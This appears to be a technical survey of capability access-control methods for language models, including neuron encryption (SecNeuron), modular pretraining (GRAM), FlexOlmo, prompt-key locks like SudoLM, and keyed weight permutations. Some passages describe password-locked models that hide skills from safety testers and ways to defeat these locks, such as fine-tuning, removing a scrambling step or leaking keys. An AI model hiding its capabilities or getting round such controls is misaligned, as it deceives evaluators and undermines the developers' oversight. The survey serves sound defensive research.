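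A policy alone would do little here. Every deployer downloads the same file, so if a software firm published its few hundred bytes of AES keys, anyone with the model could unlock the coding function. The theorem's guarantee holds for a task only while everyone permitted to use it keeps the keys private.

### Accuracy on barred and permitted tasks

Wang and colleagues tested six language models with between 6.7 and 30 billion parameters, from the OPT, Galactica and Gemma-2 families. Some experiments used two tasks, such as Code and Health, and others used five, with several combinations of permissions for a single encrypted model. They always measured next-token accuracy, in percent, and gave the model the real text up to each token it had to predict. The table shows the five-task results, with an asterisk on each barred task.

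| Model | Barred | Health | Email | Code | Math | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | Nothing | 47.21 | 60.74 | 71.71 | 65.76 | 55.89 |
| OPT-6.7B | Health | 25.66* | 60.57 | 71.41 | 65.54 | 55.42 |
| OPT-6.7B | Story | 46.70 | 59.58 | 71.12 | 65.82 | 21.93* |
| OPT-6.7B | Email, Code | 46.28 | 28.88* | 25.00* | 62.06 | 55.31 |
| OPT-6.7B | Email, Code, Story | 45.58 | 28.01* | 24.76* | 62.23 | 23.50* |
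| Gemma-2-27B | Nothing | 53.99 | 63.03 | 81.99 | 86.35 | 60.08 |
| Gemma-2-27B | Health | 28.45* | 63.23 | 80.89 | 86.51 | 60.51 |
| Gemma-2-27B | Health, Code | 27.76* | 59.95 | 50.75* | 84.95 | 59.41 |
| Gemma-2-27B | Health, Math | 27.00* | 60.56 | 78.20 | 47.03* | 59.25 |
| Gemma-2-27B | Health, Email, Code | 21.64* | 29.44* | 36.73* | 82.69 | 55.95 |

Barring Health on OPT-6.7B cuts Health accuracy from 47.21% to 25.66%, while every other task loses less than half a percentage point. If four deployers with permission for Email, Code, Math and Story respectively pooled their neurons, they would get this same model, with Health still at 25.66%.

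According to the paper's abstract, SecNeuron keeps scores on barred tasks below 25% and lowers scores on permitted tasks by no more than 2%. Neither limit holds throughout the table. Only four of the 15 scores on barred tasks are below 25%. If the 2% means percentage points, which is the more generous reading, seven of the 25 scores on permitted tasks still fall by more than that. The largest drop is in Gemma-2's Story score, which falls from 60.08% to 55.95% when the other three tasks are barred.

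The abstract's claim fits the two-task experiments better, though Wang and colleagues describe even those more cautiously. They report that accuracy on a barred task either drops by more than 40% or ends below 25%. Gemma-2 misses even this weaker standard on barred Code, where its accuracy drops by 38% to 50.75%.

The last row suggests a reason. With Code barred, Gemma-2's Code score is 36.73% when Email is also barred, 14 points lower than when Email is permitted. The two settings differ only in the neurons that the Email permission opens, so some of those neurons probably also help the model code. A higher τ for Code might lower the score, but it can't lock neurons that are also on the Email list.

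An image model gave similar results. When Wang and colleagues treated four groups of pictures as separate tasks, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 17% and 34% on barred groups, and by up to 3.75 points on permitted groups.

Losses outside the listed tasks may be larger. Wang and colleagues measure collateral loss only on tasks included in their scoring rule, so they would miss damage to translation, for example. Pochinkov and Schoots measured it on the Pile, a broad collection of text from which they had filtered most of the code. In OPT-6.7B, they reduced code accuracy by about 35% with a 5% loss on general text, and by about 80% with a 20% loss. Barring Email and Code with SecNeuron reduces code accuracy by 65%, which is between those two reductions. The methods differ, so the loss on general text may too, but a developer should measure it before promising a deployer that a lock causes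 a 2% loss.

The choice of models may also have helped. Pochinkov and Schoots found it easier to separate code from other text in OPT and Galactica than in the Pythia models. They suspect this is because OPT and Galactica were trained with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons and may make the rest more specialised. They also found it harder to separate Python from other code than to separate code from general text, which supports Wang and colleagues' advice to treat similar skills as one task.

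### What next-token accuracy shows

A score of 25% is far above chance, because the model chooses from tens of thousands of tokens, not from four options. A model with that score still captures a good deal about which words follow which. It is hard to tell how much skill a given score represents, and two other experiments show that score and skill are only loosely related.

Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built a predictor that doesn't use a neural network. It finds the longest stretch of the most recent text that also occurs in a collection of trillions of tokens, and predicts the token that most often followed it there. Its predictions are right 47% of the time, about the same as OPT-6.7B's unrestricted score on Health, although the test texts differ. A program can therefore reach this accuracy by matching phrases, without being able to make a reliable diagnosis.

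People, however, are bad at predicting the next token. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), 60 participants guessed the next token of ordinary text and did worse than every language model in the study, including one with only 125 million parameters. Practising for more than an hour didn't close the gap. A low score therefore doesn't rule out being able to write and reason well.

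A drop in one model's score is more informative than the score itself, because the test text and the tokens stay the same. Small drops compound when a model writes several tokens in a row. If each token were independent, a model with 82% accuracy would reproduce a ten-token line of code exactly about 14% of the time, and one with 50.75% accuracy about 0.1% of the time. Real tokens aren't independent, and a program can be correct without matching the test text. But the calculation suggests why a model that predicts half the tokens in existing code, perhaps mostly brackets and repeated names, may struggle to write its own.

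In their one example of actual output, Wang and colleagues asked Gemma-2-27B for a program that could form part of ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. The unrestricted model wrote code that met the request. With Code barred, the model could still do the permitted Math task but produced no meaningful code, even at an accuracy above 35%. On a separate dataset of malicious code, barring Code reduced accuracy from 59% to 15%. These results are good evidence of serious damage to the model's coding ability, but one example doesn't establish what the model can do at 50.75%.

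For a coding task, the direct test would be to run many programs written by the locked model. For Health, it would be to grade the model's answers to medical questions. Permitted tasks need the same tests, because a hospital needs correct diagnoses, however predictable their wording is.

### Personal data and training data

Wang and colleagues tested whether SecNeuron protects the training data for a barred task by attacking OPT-6.7B with Story permitted. When they barred Email, the success rate of an attack that tries to reconstruct personal details from a collection of company emails fell from about 30% to less than 5%.

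They also tested membership inference, in which an attacker tries to determine whether the developer trained the model on a particular collection of text. They measured the attack's success by AUROC, the probability that it scores a piece of training data higher than an unrelated text. Blocking a task based on scientific papers reduced AUROC to about 50%, the same as random guessing.

Both attacks use the model's predictions, so they become less effective when the model predicts emails or papers badly. The results show that a deployer can't easily extract the data from the locked model as delivered. They don't show whether neurons shared with Story still hold some of the data, which a deployer might recover by retraining the model.

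### Do tasks have neurons of their own?

SecNeuron depends on each task having enough neurons that other tasks don't need. Recent studies disagree about how common such neurons are, and much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts as a task.

The most favourable evidence comes from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026), which studied 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters and grouped the tasks into language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, the researchers found the 0.1% of neurons with the most influence on the answer, then replaced those neurons' activations with ones from a version of the problem that had a different answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same group, but by only 2.5% on tasks in other groups.

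This supports locking tasks that are far apart, but it is less encouraging for tasks in the same group, such as arithmetic and computer code, which both fall under formal reasoning. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) tested three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, using nearly the same activation measure as SecNeuron, and found that code and mathematics share neurons. Switching off the 2% of neurons most selective for code reduced accuracy on mathematical word problems by 16 to 24 percentage points more than switching off random neurons did.

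Barring a hospital from coding might therefore make its model worse at calculating drug doses. In SecNeuron's five-task results, barring Code together with other tasks lowered the Math score by only 1.4 to 3.7 points. But that score measures how well the model predicts the next word of a physics text, so it could stay high even if the model became worse at getting the right answer.

Academic subjects were harder still to separate. Armstrong and colleagues compared biomedicine, quantitative subjects, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. Of 939,008 neurons across the three models, none had more than 60% of its activity on a single subject. When they compared English, Spanish, Chinese and code, about 1% of neurons exceeded 60%. Switching off a language's neurons did at least 37 times as much damage to that language as to the others on average, but the ratio for subjects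 was at most 2.4.

The models did distinguish between subjects, since a simple classifier could identify the subject from the activations more than 85% of the time. But most of the neurons involved were shared between subjects. Armstrong and colleagues suggest this is because biology and physics questions are written in much the same English, while different languages use different tokens, so training on them adjusts different neurons.

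It is then surprising that SecNeuron could bar Health with so little effect on physics. One possible reason is that it locks many more neurons, about 12% of feed-forward neurons for one task compared with 2% in Armstrong and colleagues' experiments. Another is that its datasets, which include biomedical questions, emails, source code and children's stories, differ in style as well as subject. The scoring rule may therefore be selecting neurons for a dataset's vocabulary and format as much as for its knowledge. That would be a problem even if the Health dataset represented clinical diagnosis well.

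*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that models often encode the same fact separately for different kinds of task, so a lock based on one kind of question might leave the fact available through another. The separation is also incomplete, so suppressing a fact for one task sometimes damages performance on others. A developer could check for both problems by using questions and answers to choose the Health neurons, then testing the locked model on something different, such as patient notes.

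### Neurons that help and neurons that hinder

Activation also may not be the right thing to measure. Li, Pang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* that an active neuron may be hurting performance on a task. Their method, NeuronLLM, uses multiple-choice questions.

1. It makes three versions of each question with the options in a different order, so that a lucky guess counts for less.
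2. For each neuron, it estimates how the probability of the correct option, relative to the three wrong ones, changes as the neuron's activation rises from zero to its normal value.
3. It adds up these effects over the sample questions. Neurons with the highest totals are "good" for the task and those with the lowest are "bad". Neurons that are good on one question and bad on another don't count.

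Li and colleagues then changed 100 neurons, about 0.03% of the feed-forward neurons in LLaMA 2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta. Silencing good neurons and doubling the activation of bad ones reduced accuracy by an average of 51.4% across four language tasks. Encryption could reproduce only the silencing of good neurons, which reduced accuracy by 42.1% on its own. Changing the 100 most active neurons instead had almost no effect.

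These figures are probably somewhat too favourable, because the tests used only 100 questions for each task and Li and colleagues report the best of several mixtures of good and bad neurons. The comparison with active neurons isn't a direct test of SecNeuron, since SecNeuron penalises neurons that other tasks use and locks around 60,000 neurons in OPT-6.7B. But it suggests that SecNeuron needs to lock so many partly because activation is a poor guide to what a neuron does. Some of the neurons it locks may even have been making the barred task harder. Wang and colleagues say that a developer can substitute a better measure without changing the encryption, and one like NeuronLLM's would be worth trying.

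A better measure wouldn't remove the overlap between tasks, because some neurons matter to more than one. Li and colleagues found neurons that mattered to several of their four tasks, and interfering with 100 of these reduced accuracy on all four, by 38.5% on average in LLaMA 2-7B. Adjusting another set of neurons to improve commonsense reasoning made the model 18.3% worse at judging the sentiment of a sentence. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) found that tasks shared at least 5% of the most influential neurons in two Gemma models, although excluding the shared neurons from each task's list still left some specific to that task. One task in a third model, GPT-OSS-20B, had almost no overlap with the others, so the amount of sharing depends on the model as well as the task.

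The neurons that matter to a task may vary from one question to the next. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks in five models and identified the 10% of neurons that mattered most to each example. They then looked for neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples. Switching these off reduced performance on that task by 27 to 29 percentage points more than on other tasks, and a developer would want this selectivity. But the recurring neurons typically made up only about 4% of those identified for any one example.

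SecNeuron averages activations over many sample texts, so it may favour neurons that recur across those texts and miss ones that matter only to unusual inputs. A deployer could look for questions from a barred task that the locked model still answers well. A few such questions would hardly change the model's average accuracy on that task.

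## Can a model be trained so that its capabilities can be separated?

SecNeuron has to find each task's neurons after training has mixed the tasks together. A developer who plans for access control before training can decide where each capability will go. The simplest way is to put different capabilities in different models.

### A filtered model for every profile

Data filtering removes text about a subject from the training data, so the model has little chance to learn it. A developer could choose the capabilities for each profile, filter the data to match, and train a separate model from scratch. The hospital's model would contain no hidden hacking skill for an intruder to unlock.

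Filtering can be very effective. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content from the training data token by token, which harmed other abilities less than removing whole documents. Their largest filtered models did only about as well on medical text as ordinary models trained with 7,000 times less computation.

The drawback is that every profile needs its own training run, which is expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) presents gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a method meant to approximate separately filtered models, which the paper treats as the gold standard, with a single run. The technology company AE Studio published the method in July 2026, working with the AI developer Anthropic.

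### Choosing which weights learn from which text

During training, a model predicts the next token, and the software works out how to change each weight to reduce the error. These changes are called gradients. Normally every weight learns from every text. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) proposed blocking some gradients depending on the text, so that the whole network can help with a prediction but only chosen parts learn from that text.

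In one experiment, researchers directed the learning from 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the model's loss (its prediction error) by 1.69 on virology text and 1.94 on ordinary web text. The damage was concentrated in virology only after some repair training on ordinary text. Even after further training on two virology examples, loss was still 0.18 above its original level on virology text and 0.03 above it on web text.

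The effect on virology was almost as large when the researchers excluded the 20 chosen tokens from the measurement. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Once some neurons specialise in the labelled text, they also respond to related text without labels. That reduces the error on the unlabelled text, so the rest of the network has less to learn from it.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) improved gradient routing and used it to remove biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. Filtering out only the biology articles left related knowledge in articles on medicine and chemistry, but filtering those out as well made the model worse at both subjects. Gradient routing removed more biology than either filter for the same loss of other knowledge, though it slowed general learning by about 6%. The resulting model had one removable part, whereas GRAM produces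 several.

### How GRAM trains a core and its modules

The developer first divides the training data into general text and one dataset for each restricted domain. It then adds a small module of extra neurons for each domain to every feed-forward layer, beside the main feed-forward part. In the 800-million-parameter model that Roland and colleagues built, the main part had 6,400 neurons per layer and each module had 640. The layer computes

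output = core(x) + m₁·virology(x) + m₂·cyber(x) + m₃·nuclear(x) + m₄·Lisp(x)

where each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. The core network, meaning everything outside the modules, is always on. Which parts run and learn depends on the batch, a group of texts that the model processes together.

| Batch | What runs | What learns |
|---|---|---|
| General text, 80% of the time | Core | Core |
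| General text, 20% of the time | Core and one random module | Both |
| Virology text, half the time | Core and virology module | Both |
| Virology text, half the time | Core and virology module | Virology module only |

The other three domains follow the same pattern as virology. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives a simpler account, in which only the virology module learns from virology text. In this experiment, the core also learned from half of the virology batches, so deleting the module can't remove everything the model learned from them.

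After training, the developer can delete any module or switch it off at run time. This removes the module's term from the sum, and the core keeps working because it was trained on general text both with and without modules.

### What a compute ratio of 0.61 means

Roland and colleagues score their models by comparing them with a baseline, an ordinary model trained on all the data:

compute ratio = (training steps the baseline needed to reach the same loss) ÷ (training steps in the baseline's whole run)

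They measure the baseline's loss about 100 times during training and fit a curve that gives the number of steps needed to reach any loss. For example, if a model with one module deleted predicts text in that domain as well as the baseline did after 61,000 of its 100,000 training steps, the model's compute ratio is 0.61.

Training has diminishing returns, so a model that is 61% of the way through may be nearly as good as the finished one, rather than 39% worse. If loss were inversely proportional to the tenth root of the number of steps, for example, it would be only about 5% higher at that point than at the end. Ideally, a barred domain would score 0 and a permitted one at least 1. A model that does better than the baseline scores above 1.

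### Separating topics in children's stories

The first experiment used two million computer-written children's stories on 48 topics. Four topics had their own modules: deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions. Roland and colleagues compared one GRAM model of 26 million parameters with five filtered models, one trained on only the other 44 topics and four trained on those 44 plus one of the topics with a module.

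GRAM scored 0.95 on permitted special topics and 0.94 on the general stories, while filtering scored 0.96 on both. On barred topics, GRAM averaged 0.77 and filtering 0.78. Given the start of a story about a strange whirring noise, the model introduced a small glowing alien when its alien module was on and wrote an equally fluent story about tiny robots when it was off.

Roland and colleagues report scores that differ widely between barred topics, with 0.61 for deadlines and 0.90 for bygone eras. The filtered model that had seen neither topic also scored 0.90 on bygone eras, so the other stories must have taught it nearly everything it needed. Neither method can bar a topic that the model can learn from permitted text.

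Letting the core learn from restricted text more often improves performance on permitted topics but weakens isolation. When the core never learned from restricted text, the model scored 0.88 on permitted topics and 0.69 on restricted ones. Those scores rose to 1.04 and 0.89 when the core always learned from it.

### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The second experiment used a model with 800 million parameters. The training data contained 16 billion tokens of general text (web pages, code and scientific papers) and about 40 million tokens for each of four restricted domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised or private code.

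Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with filtering and two methods that take less compute. LoRA trains a model on general text, freezes it, then trains a small set of add-on weights, called an adapter, for each domain. MaxEnt is a form of unlearning, which is meant to remove knowledge after training. It further trains a model that was trained on everything, to make its predictions on barred text as uncertain as possible. The table gives average compute ratios over five profiles, one with every domain barred and four with a single domain permitted.

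| Method | General text | Permitted domain | Barred domains | Barred domains after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| LoRA | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

GRAM nearly matches filtering with a fifth of the training computation, because filtering needs a separate run for each of the five profiles. The reduction in computation grows with the number of profiles. However, GRAM makes the model larger, since each active module adds 10% to the width of the feed-forward layers, and storing all four adds 40%.

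The last column shows the results of the researchers' attempt to restore the barred domains. They fine-tuned each model on half a million tokens from each domain, or 1.3% of that domain's training data, repeated up to 200 times, and kept the best result. MaxEnt recovered almost completely, which suggests that it had hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. GRAM recovered only a little. However, this test simulates an attacker with limited means, and Roland and colleagues expect that much more data or computation would partly restore even a filtered model.

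The scores behind these averages vary widely between domains. With only the virology module on, GRAM scored 0.07 on Lisp, 0.65 on nuclear physics and 0.76 on cybersecurity. This is probably because the researchers removed Lisp from the general code but don't describe removing pages about the other domains from the general web text, which made up 83% of the training data. Both the core and the filtered models could learn a good deal of cybersecurity from those pages.

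Matching this kind of filtering is therefore a weaker result than it sounds. Rathi and Radford's 7,000-fold slowdown would correspond to a compute ratio of roughly 0.0001, although the two experiments differ in subjects and methods. To keep a hospital from using a model's cybersecurity capabilities, a developer would probably need to find and label cybersecurity material throughout the general text, not just collect specialist papers.

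### Where GRAM differs from LoRA

LoRA did at least as well as GRAM at removing domains in this experiment. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* had claimed in its conference abstract that an earlier version of GRAM preserved capabilities better than LoRA. The July paper finds a clear advantage for GRAM only in two further tests.

A deployer may have permission for several domains and so need several modules on at once. Training never used more than one module at a time. When all four were turned on in one test, GRAM's scores fell slightly, from 0.99 to 0.95 on virology and from 0.96 to 0.90 on general text. With all four LoRA adapters on, the scores fell further, from 0.95 to 0.78 on virology and from 0.95 to 0.76 on general text.

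The other test removed the labels from half of the training data. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabelled text as general text, so their cores learned the restricted domains from it. GRAM ran and trained all its modules on this text. On barred domains, GRAM then scored 0.60, while both other methods scored 0.85. After fine-tuning, GRAM scored 0.76 and the others about 0.85.

Roland and colleagues attribute the result to absorption but haven't tested that explanation directly. They also removed the labels at random, but real labelling errors follow patterns. For example, a classifier is more likely to miss a virology passage in a general news story than one in a journal. GRAM's advantage might be smaller with such errors.

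### Scaling from 50 million to 5 billion parameters

In the third experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, using more data for the larger ones. The table shows three of these sizes, with virology permitted and the other three domains barred.

| Parameters | Filtering, barred | GRAM, barred | Filtering, after fine-tuning | GRAM, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.67 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
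| 800 million | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 5 billion | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

GRAM stays close to filtering throughout, and with both methods the model falls further behind the baseline as it grows. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can learn from any text, while larger models also learn specialist facts found only in the restricted data.

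The improvement in resistance to fine-tuning is harder to interpret, because the attack used half a million tokens per domain at every model size. That was over a fifth of each domain's training data for the smallest model but about 0.2% for the largest, so the attack was relatively weaker on larger models. Roland and colleagues also point out that larger models are still better at barred domains in absolute terms. A developer that wants to keep a dangerous skill below a fixed level therefore can't rely on a falling compute ratio.

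The largest model had one odd result, a score of 1.51 on permitted virology. The researchers attribute it to a change in how they combined gradients, and say they should have repeated the restricted data less often after making that change. They trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes, so small differences at those sizes are weak evidence.

### From attributes to modules

Each of the four modules can be on or off, so one GRAM model has 2⁴ = 16 possible profiles. The published results cover six of them: no modules, each module alone, and all four together. The ten profiles with two or three modules would probably work, because all four work well together, but they need testing.

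Roland and colleagues don't say how a developer should decide who gets which module, but attribute-based policies would fit their design well. The developer could write one policy per module, such as (Institution = Hospital) AND (Licence = True) for virology and (Institution = Security firm) for cybersecurity. A deployer would get every module whose policy its attributes satisfy. A licensed hospital's switches would be set to 1, 0, 0, 0, and a security firm's to 0, 1, 0, 0.

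GRAM's modules are simpler than SecNeuron's groups, which grow in number because tasks share neurons. GRAM's modules don't overlap, so 20 domains need only 20 modules and one core, but whatever the domains share ends up in the core, which every deployer receives.

### Served models and published weights

GRAM is mainly a proposal for models that a developer serves from its own computers, where it can check a user's permissions and set the switches for each request. The developer can also grant partial access. When Roland and colleagues multiplied a module's output by a number between 0 and 1, performance in the module's domain rose smoothly with the number, while performance on general text stayed the same.

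A switch offers no protection in an open-weight model, because the deployer controls it. Partial access fails too, because the deployer could scale a weakened module's output back up to full strength. Roland and colleagues suggest deleting the restricted modules before releasing the weights. That gives everyone the same reduced model, so it limits what the public can do but doesn't give a licensed hospital access to the restricted capabilities.

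The separation itself should carry over, which suggests two further options that Roland and colleagues neither propose nor test. The developer could publish the core and send each module only to deployers who qualify for it. At two bytes per parameter, a module of the 800-million-parameter model would be about 98 MB, so changing a deployer's permissions would need only a small download. Alternatively, the developer could publish the whole model with each module encrypted under its own policy, as SecNeuron does with groups of neurons.

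If the core really lacks the barred capability, either option would improve on locking neurons in a finished model. The fine-tuning results are relevant because they show what someone with the core but not the module can recover. However, a qualified deployer could pass a module on to others, as with SecNeuron's keys.

### Permissions that belong to the data owner

In GRAM, one developer trains the whole model and decides what to restrict. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) is designed for organisations, such as hospitals and banks, that have useful data but can't share it. Each organisation trains its own part of the model, and permissions apply to that part.

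FlexOlmo is a mixture-of-experts model. Its layers contain several feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router that chooses among them for each token. The process has four steps.

1. A developer trains a public model on public data and gives every data owner a copy.
2. Each owner adds a second expert to the copy and trains it on private data. The public weights stay frozen, so all the owners' experts learn to work with the same public model.
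3. Each owner also trains a short list of numbers that tells the router what kind of text suits its expert.
4. The developer collects the experts and these lists and joins them into one model without seeing the data.

Anyone running the model can remove an expert along with its entry in the router. No other weights were trained on that owner's data, so the remaining model contains nothing from it. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news but performed about the same on other tasks.

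The full model combined a public model of 7 billion parameters with seven experts, trained on collections that stood in for private data. Its average score on 31 tasks was 52.4, compared with 42.4 for the public model. Shi and colleagues describe the improvement as 41%, but those two averages imply 24%. The mathematics score rose from 8.2 to 48.5, while the news writing score rose only from 76.0 to 80.7. Withholding the news expert would therefore protect the owner's articles, but it would not control access to the task, because users could still write news with the rest of the model.

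Sharing an expert can also reveal some of the data it was trained on. Shi and colleagues gave models the openings of 10,000 documents from the mathematics collection and counted how many the models could continue almost word for word. The rate was 1.6% for a model trained on that collection alone, 0.7% for FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert, and 0.1% for a model that had never seen the collection. For sensitive data, they recommend training with differential privacy, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one record.

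*MetaMoE* (2026) also objects that the router entry reveals the average of the numerical summaries of the owner's documents. FlexOlmo starts the entry at that average but adjusts it during training, so the published entry may not match the average exactly. A hospital might still be unwilling to publish even an approximate average computed from patient records.

FlexOlmo is also impractical for a large number of owners because each expert has over 4 billion parameters. *FlexMoRE* (2026) tests much smaller adapters in place of these experts. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) goes further and gives each of about six million Wikipedia articles its own combination of 100 neurons per layer from a shared pool of 8,000. Switching off an article's combination removed facts found only in that article and kept those that other articles also contained.

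That design suits a served model better than a published one. Each neuron in the pool is shared by about 75,000 articles on average, so a deployer with permission for a large collection would also receive most of the neurons used for the other articles.

### What remains untested

Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models and is not sure it ever will. Roland and colleagues warn that adding it to a real training process would take considerable work. They also haven't tested whether training the finished model to follow instructions would strengthen or weaken the separation. A hospital would need a model that had been trained to follow instructions.

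All the scores measure next-token prediction, so, as with SecNeuron's results, it is unclear what a restricted model can do in practice. The researchers consider entangled knowledge a deeper problem, since some dangerous skills may depend so heavily on ordinary biology or programming that no method can separate them. The scores of 0.90 for bygone eras and 0.76 for cybersecurity may reflect mild cases of this entanglement.

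When Roland and colleagues posted their work on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models could learn continually and work out missing knowledge for themselves. Someone replied that it would. If a model had to learn virology from material in its prompt, they argued, the developer of a closed model could watch for such material, and supplying millions of tokens of it would make misuse more expensive. Only the added expense would apply to open-weight models, because their developers can't see deployers' prompts.

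## Can a secret key unlock extra capabilities in weights everyone has?

A developer could publish all of a model's weights and give qualified deployers a short secret that unlocks extra capabilities. This differs from using removable modules, which the developer leaves out of the public file and sends only to qualified deployers. Researchers first put the secret in the prompt as ordinary text. In June 2026, a group from the research institute Mila, McGill University and ServiceNow Research published a method in which the secret is a set of instructions for rearranging the weights.

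### Passwords in the prompt

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. They wanted to find out whether safety testers could uncover deliberately hidden skills, not to control access. For coding, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on answers from a strong coding model when the prompt contained the password, and on answers from a much weaker 1-billion-parameter model when it didn't. The trained model therefore learned to write poor code by default.

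They also tried a separate password for each domain, which is close to task-level control. These locks were less precise than a single password. The models did better without the password and worse with it, especially when the domains were hard to tell apart, such as easier and harder mathematics problems.

*SUDOLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar method for access control. The key is a string of ten random tokens that an authorised user puts in the system prompt. The model refuses questions about a restricted subject unless the prompt contains the key. It answers all other questions with or without the key.

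SudoLM learns this through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred and one rejected. For a medical question with the key, the preferred answer is a detailed reply and the rejected one is a refusal. Without the key, the two change places. For each pair, training reduces

loss = −log σ(β log[p(preferred) / p₀(preferred)] − β log[p(rejected) / p₀(rejected)])

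where p is the probability that the model now gives an answer, p₀ is the probability before this training, β sets the strength of the effect, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. At the start, p equals p₀ and the loss is 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.22.

### SudoLM's medical test

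For the medical test, Liu and colleagues used about 7,320 exchanges between patients and doctors from an online forum. They kept a fifth of these for testing and added 1,000 questions that GPT-4 wrote on other subjects. Three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters answered or refused correctly at least 99.7% of the time. When asked why teeth felt rough after whitening, one model gave a detailed explanation if it had the key and otherwise advised consulting a professional.

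GPT-4 also scored the answers against the doctors' replies. With the key, the Llama 3 model scored 92.5, about the same as a model fine-tuned on the forum data without a lock (91.8). The original model scored 81.2, so its weights already held much of the material. SudoLM therefore mostly controls whether medical knowledge appears in the model's answers. The locked model refuses unless given the key, but the capability remains in the weights.

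A second test restricted facts about 20 of 200 invented authors. Accuracy was lower, at 95% to 98%, perhaps because questions about restricted authors look much like questions about the others. In both tests, Liu and colleagues tried 30 wrong keys on each model, and the models refused every time.

The main weakness of a prompt credential is retraining, rather than someone guessing the key. The credential only selects between behaviours that are both in the weights, so someone who can retrain the model can make the restricted behaviour appear without it. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that SudoLM has a single fixed key and only two levels of access, so it can't give a hospital and a software firm different permissions.

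Credentials of this kind are better suited to a deployer that restricts its own users. *sudoLLM* (2025) describes a system that intercepts each request and rewrites it to carry the right authorisation signal. According to the paper, the scheme adds no security if passwords leak or an adversary gets direct access to the model's responses.

*Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (Khan, 2025) uses separate keys for general, coding and mathematics requests. The serving software scrambles the model's internal numbers just before the output step unless the request comes with the right key. A model with 3 billion parameters gave suitable answers to 93–96% of prompts with the right key and 3–8% with a wrong one. A deployer that runs the model on its own machines can defeat this method by removing the scrambling step.

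### A key that rearranges the weights

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a design called a Tiered Language Model (TLM). Its key is a permutation of the model's parameters, written as a list of swaps. Most swaps exchange neurons between two layers, and the rest exchange attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of each layer. Together, the swaps move about 5% of the parameters. The file runs as an ordinary public model until someone applies the key, which rearranges the same numbers into a second model that the developer can train to do more.

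A toy model with two layers of one neuron each shows why position matters. Each layer adds its output to the running value, as in a transformer.

- Neuron A takes the running value v and adds 2 × max(0, v).
- Neuron B takes the running value v and adds max(0, v − 2).

| Arrangement | Start | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public: A, then B | 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| Keyed: B, then A | 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 |

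The public model outputs 4 and the keyed model outputs 3, although no weight has changed its value. The swap has to be between layers because a layer adds up the outputs of its neurons, so exchanging two neurons within it would not change the output.

McGill-NLP's *TLM-70M*, the web page for one of the released models, explains that applying the same list of swaps again restores the public model exactly. The researchers have published models with 20 million to 650 million parameters. The TLM-70M page includes the key with the weights, so the lock doesn't stop anyone from running either arrangement.

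*On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks* (Guo, Wu and Weinberger, 2020) is the closest earlier work. It shows how an industrial spy might smuggle a secret model out of a company inside a harmless one. Each key shuffles the weights of an image classifier into a network for a different task. One classifier learned four tasks under four keys, and its accuracy on each was within 0.7 percentage points of that of a network trained on that task alone.

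### Training one set of weights to work both ways

A developer can't add this kind of key to a model that has already been trained. When El Feghali and colleagues randomly rearranged 5% of the parameters of Qwen-3-8B, an open-weight model, its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 74.7% to 50.8%. A model has to be trained from the start to work with its weights in both arrangements. SecNeuron, by contrast, can encrypt an already trained model.

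Training has two stages, and the 5% of parameters that the key moves learn differently from the rest.

| Stage | The movable 5% | The other 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Joint pretraining on public text | Learn only from the keyed model's errors | Learn from both models' errors, weighted equally |
| Fine-tuning on private text | Learn from the keyed model's errors, with a penalty for changing the public model | Stay fixed |

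In the first stage, both models learn general skills from the same public text. The public model uses the movable parameters but has no influence over how they change, so it learns to rely mainly on the other 95%. This prepares it for the second stage, when the movable parameters change again to store the private capability.

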